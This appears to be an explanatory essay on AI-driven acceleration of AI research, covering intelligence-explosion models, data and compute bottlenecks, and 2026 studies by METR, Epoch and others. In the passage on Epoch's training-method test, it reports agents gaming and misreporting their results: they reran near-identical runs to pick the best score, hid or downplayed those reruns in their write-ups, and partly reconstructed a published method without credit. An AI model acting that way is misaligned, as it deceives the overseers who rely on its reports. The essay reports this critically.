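The model also assumes that AI does all of the research. As Thorstad notes, if AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic, and the limit rises if the remaining share shrinks. If AI can speed up all but a hundredth of the work, the limit is a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the share of tasks that only humans can do as shrinking while the technology improves. On this view, making the AI more capable can remove the bottleneck, but running more copies of the same AI can't.

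Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how far AI is from sustaining an acceleration in its own progress without more staff or compute. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and there are signs that the gain per point has been rising, so the result is evidence against a self-sustaining explosion today but only weak evidence about next year.

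Crossing the threshold might only produce a spurt, because AI helps most with the tasks that are easiest to score. If training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even cutting that process's compute to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that such a spurt would stall unless AI also sped up the harder part.

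### How long one turn of the loop takes

In the first row of the table, infinitely many doublings fit into 41 months. Nobody seriously expects infinite capability, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), shows that it is hard to get even in theory. One turn of the loop runs from one AI to the improved AI that does the next round of research. If every turn takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many turns fit into any finite period. Each turn adds a finite amount of capability, so the total stays finite however large the gains are.

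A vertical limit therefore requires the time per turn to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total to stay finite. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink towards zero too slowly, so their total grows without bound. The total stays finite if each turn takes half as long as the last, as in the earlier example of design times.

For the first row, suppose that better software reaches the AI researchers only once every three months, since large training runs can currently take that long or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If everything else stays the same, the software is about 73 times as good as at the start by month 42, when the smooth formula has already reached infinity. Four turns later, at month 54, it is about 370,000 times as good. Ord's result rules out the vertical limit in this case, but it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

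Other limits would presumably apply before then. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened each turn, settle into a faster exponential once the turns could get no shorter, and finally flatten out. Some turns are already very short, since an AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds. But the gains from those rewrites alone would probably run out soon, and better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) takes months. Ord also warns that even without an explosion, a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

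### Whether data runs out

AI models learn from data, much of it written by people, and people can't supply exponentially more of it. Forethought replies that part of software progress is learning the same things from less data, so an explosion would not need ever more data.

It takes two other problems more seriously. Companies now improve their training data by drawing on human knowledge, for instance by paying experts to demonstrate tasks. Once AI surpasses the experts, it has to produce better examples itself, which is harder. AI also understands today's methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs that use them. When an AI invents a new method, no such material exists, and current AIs learn poorly from a handful of papers.

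Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. If each doubling in the first row took 50% longer, the first three would take 18, 12.7 and 9 months, so progress would still accelerate, but the total would rise from 41 months to about 61. Forethought thinks it unlikely that data problems would make an explosion take more than twice as long, though it accepts that they might significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

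The weak point is the assumption that the handicap stays constant. If it grew by 41% with every doubling, it would cancel the acceleration in the first row. With $r$ at 1.2, growth of only 12% per doubling would be enough. Forethought gives sensible reasons to expect a constant handicap, such as that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. But nobody has measured the handicap for AIs that are better than the best human researchers.

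### Whether labour can replace compute

Compute is a more serious obstacle. Chollet's claim that better brains would just run into another bottleneck is most plausible here, because AI researchers need compute to test their ideas and can't create chips by thinking. The question is how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, the inputs are like taxis and drivers, and hiring more drivers achieves nothing without more taxis. When it is high, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ for AI companies. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute need not prevent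 an intelligence explosion. When they account for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments at the scale of the largest models, their estimate of $\sigma$ is about zero.

If $\sigma$ is zero and the supply of compute is fixed, extra AI labour eventually adds nothing, and $a$ falls to zero. Even with $r$ at 2, the doublings would then take 12, 17 and 24 months. The argument for a software explosion can therefore depend on whether researchers need to run experiments at full scale.

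Researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones, as Chan and colleagues note, and more research might improve these extrapolations. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more small experiments. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests that small experiments miss some of what matters at large scale. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. OpenAI evidently finds experiments valuable, though it might use its compute differently if it had a million excellent AI researchers to choose which ones to run.

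Progress would also continue under a compute bottleneck, but its pace would depend on the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that the total stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. More capable AI can earn money to buy more chips, but building them takes far longer than copying software.

Better data could settle much of this. Whitfill and Wu say their estimates are limited by the data on compute and wages, and they plan randomised trials to measure $\sigma$ directly. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much compute AI companies use to run AI systems that do research.

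## What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

In 2026, researchers began to measure how much AI contributes to AI research, and their results at first seem to conflict. In two tests, AI agents had to solve a research problem on their own, and they failed both times. But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

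AI companies already have examples of one model helping to make another. In July, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller one, Luna, saving the company's researchers several weeks. (Post-training is everything that follows pretraining, such as rewarding a model for correct answers.) According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Sol did this autonomously from a fairly vague prompt. But Luna is smaller, so it is unlikely to be better than Sol at making the next model. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that neither model reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. We also can't infer from one announced success how often such attempts fail.

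### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on research that computers cannot score. Some AI developers had tried this by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

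Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave each question to an AI agent and asked researchers who had spent months on that question to grade the result. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

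The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use, further credit for experiments, its own computer and web access. Each agent could delegate work to sub-agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did the engineering very well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. The only technical problem that people had to fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

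The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject"). Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what counts as a publishable result. They tested ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings. One tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work.
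- They responded to criticism without imagination. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.
- They didn't back out of dead ends. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.
- They used their resources badly. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of the money for AI use unspent.
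- They drifted away from their instructions, and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. If such reviewers can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts as a reward in training, much as it now uses tests to train coding agents. Open-ended research would then have something closer to the automatic win-or-loss signal that programs learn from in Go. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

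Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, they may have preferred their own approach, and some of them were co-authors of the study. Still, the failures don't seem peculiar to one model, because nearly all of them recurred when Kirgis and colleagues gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol with different software. A bigger uncertainty, which Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, is how much of a leading AI company's progress comes from open-ended questions like these and how much from raising well-defined scores.

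### Reinventing a training method

The research organisation Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent something new when they did have a score to improve. It asked them to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the human method, known as SDPO. When a model learns to program by trial and error, it usually gets a single number for each attempt, such as 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. A 0 doesn't show which part of a long program was wrong, but the computer often produces an error message that helps locate the mistake. SDPO uses such messages to give the model much more detailed feedback, without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

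Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to beat a strong existing method. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's best method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seemed to have got even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

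Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and picking the best. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out altogether.

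Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents tended to give up attractive claims in favour of negative results, possibly because Epoch's agents, unlike theirs, had a metric to improve. If so, people may have to check AI's results most carefully on the research tasks it does best.

Epoch also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which did better but did not match SDPO. Their results are harder to interpret because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing SDPO without crediting it. It had also searched the starting code for the method's name, so its score is mostly evidence that it remembered the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. The newer models' failures are more informative than their successes because they suggest that even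 an agent that knows the idea can have trouble making it work.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIs. SDPO is a published success, and human researchers presumably try many training methods that fail and are never published. A typical research team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. Epoch tested only one method, so we can't infer how often an agent would succeed across many problems.

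### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR assessed how fast a company that uses AI heavily is improving its models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on this for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval allows for noise in the data under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, its estimates ranged from 1.1, hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

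METR also considered other evidence and judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the 1.4 could be the misleading estimate. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress used to be comparatively slow, so some of the acceleration may be catching up.

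METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, this means that if the pace went from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI. But METR had no decisive evidence for the 80%, Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's role, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

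A doubled pace could also come from a single jump, with no further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He argues that the internal models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

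*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the finding most relevant to Hanson's and Chollet's objections, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed the analysis behind it.

METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, since a competitor could use a description of what speeds up research. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

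### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy also uses a doubling as its threshold. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

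Anthropic had been more cautious in its public risk report in August, acknowledging a considerable speed-up from AI but putting it below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

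Cotra reports that Anthropic said in an early November filing for its sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The definition counts expected progress as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could meet the threshold based on a forecast. That would not independently confirm METR's measurement.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the output of Anthropic's researchers by much more than that, because their work is only one of the inputs. Cotra estimates the labour uplift in three steps:

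1. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through compute multipliers, the techniques that get more out of the same compute. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling a year, or two in total. Twice that pace is four doublings a year. If training compute still supplies one of them, compute multipliers must supply three, so researchers have to find them three times as fast. If multipliers had supplied two-thirds of the old progress, the factor would be 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
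2. Finding multipliers takes both labour ($L$) and compute for experiments ($C$). Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times C}$. If AI doesn't change the supply of compute, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. This gives a labour uplift of four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose that, at the old pace, research effort had to double every year to keep up with the rising difficulty. At twice the pace, it has to quadruple. If hiring and new chips still only double it, AI has to supply another doubling each year. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift needed is now about ten.

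Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving a researcher ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. It differs from having ten times as many staff, because people get in each other's way.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 and the same equal shares for labour and compute, compute multipliers would have to arrive 1.8 times as fast, which implies an uplift of only about three. If labour counted for 40% of research output and compute for 60%, Cotra's range of four to nine would become roughly six to sixteen. If labour and compute were as hard to substitute for each other as Whitfill and Wu's near-zero estimate implies, extra labour alone could not have doubled the pace. So if AI labour did cause the acceleration, that is some evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck.

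Cotra points out that ten is close to the uplift of about twelve that Anthropic's staff report for themselves. This is weak support, since the staff figure comes from informal polls on the company's internal chat. METR gave those polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

The third step matters most for whether AI's help compounds. If ideas get harder to find at the rate Cotra assumes, Anthropic could sustain twice its old rate of progress only if newer models helped more than older ones. AI's help would then be compounding, but it might only offset the growing difficulty, in which case progress would not accelerate further. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would require the help to grow faster than the difficulty.

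### Why an agent can fail alone and still speed up a team

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten weeks, eight for engineering and two for choosing the approach and judging the results. If an AI does the engineering in half a week, the project takes two and a half weeks, a fourfold speed-up. If the same AI did everything, it might finish sooner but produce a worthless paper. Kirgis and colleagues' agents began with hypotheses much like the experts' but went wrong when they abandoned those hypotheses after weak tests. A supervisor could have told them within minutes to try a larger dataset. Consistent with this division of labour, METR reports that AI had not yet independently carried out major, high-impact training tasks at Anthropic.

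The same example gives a reason to doubt Cotra's estimate. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would take two weeks, so the speed-up could not exceed fivefold. A tenfold speed-up requires that choosing and judging took less than a tenth of people's time to begin with, or that AI speeds up that work too. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, but that percentage doesn't measure how much time the decisions take or how much depends on them. In the study of personas, one early choice of method shaped almost six days of work.

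Checking also takes time. A researcher who received Fable 5's write-up would have had to find the reruns to learn that the method was useless. If AI produces ten times as many results and people can't check them any faster, checking limits how fast research can progress.

Another likely reason is that much of a company's work has a clear score, and AI does best on such work. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR warns that its result may not carry over to messier work. AI may therefore have doubled how fast benchmark scores rise without doubling progress on messier work.

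The tests and the assessment also covered different models. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while METR's data ran to October and included models that Anthropic had not released. METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Some of the failures may already be out of date. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which should show whether better models also have better research judgement.
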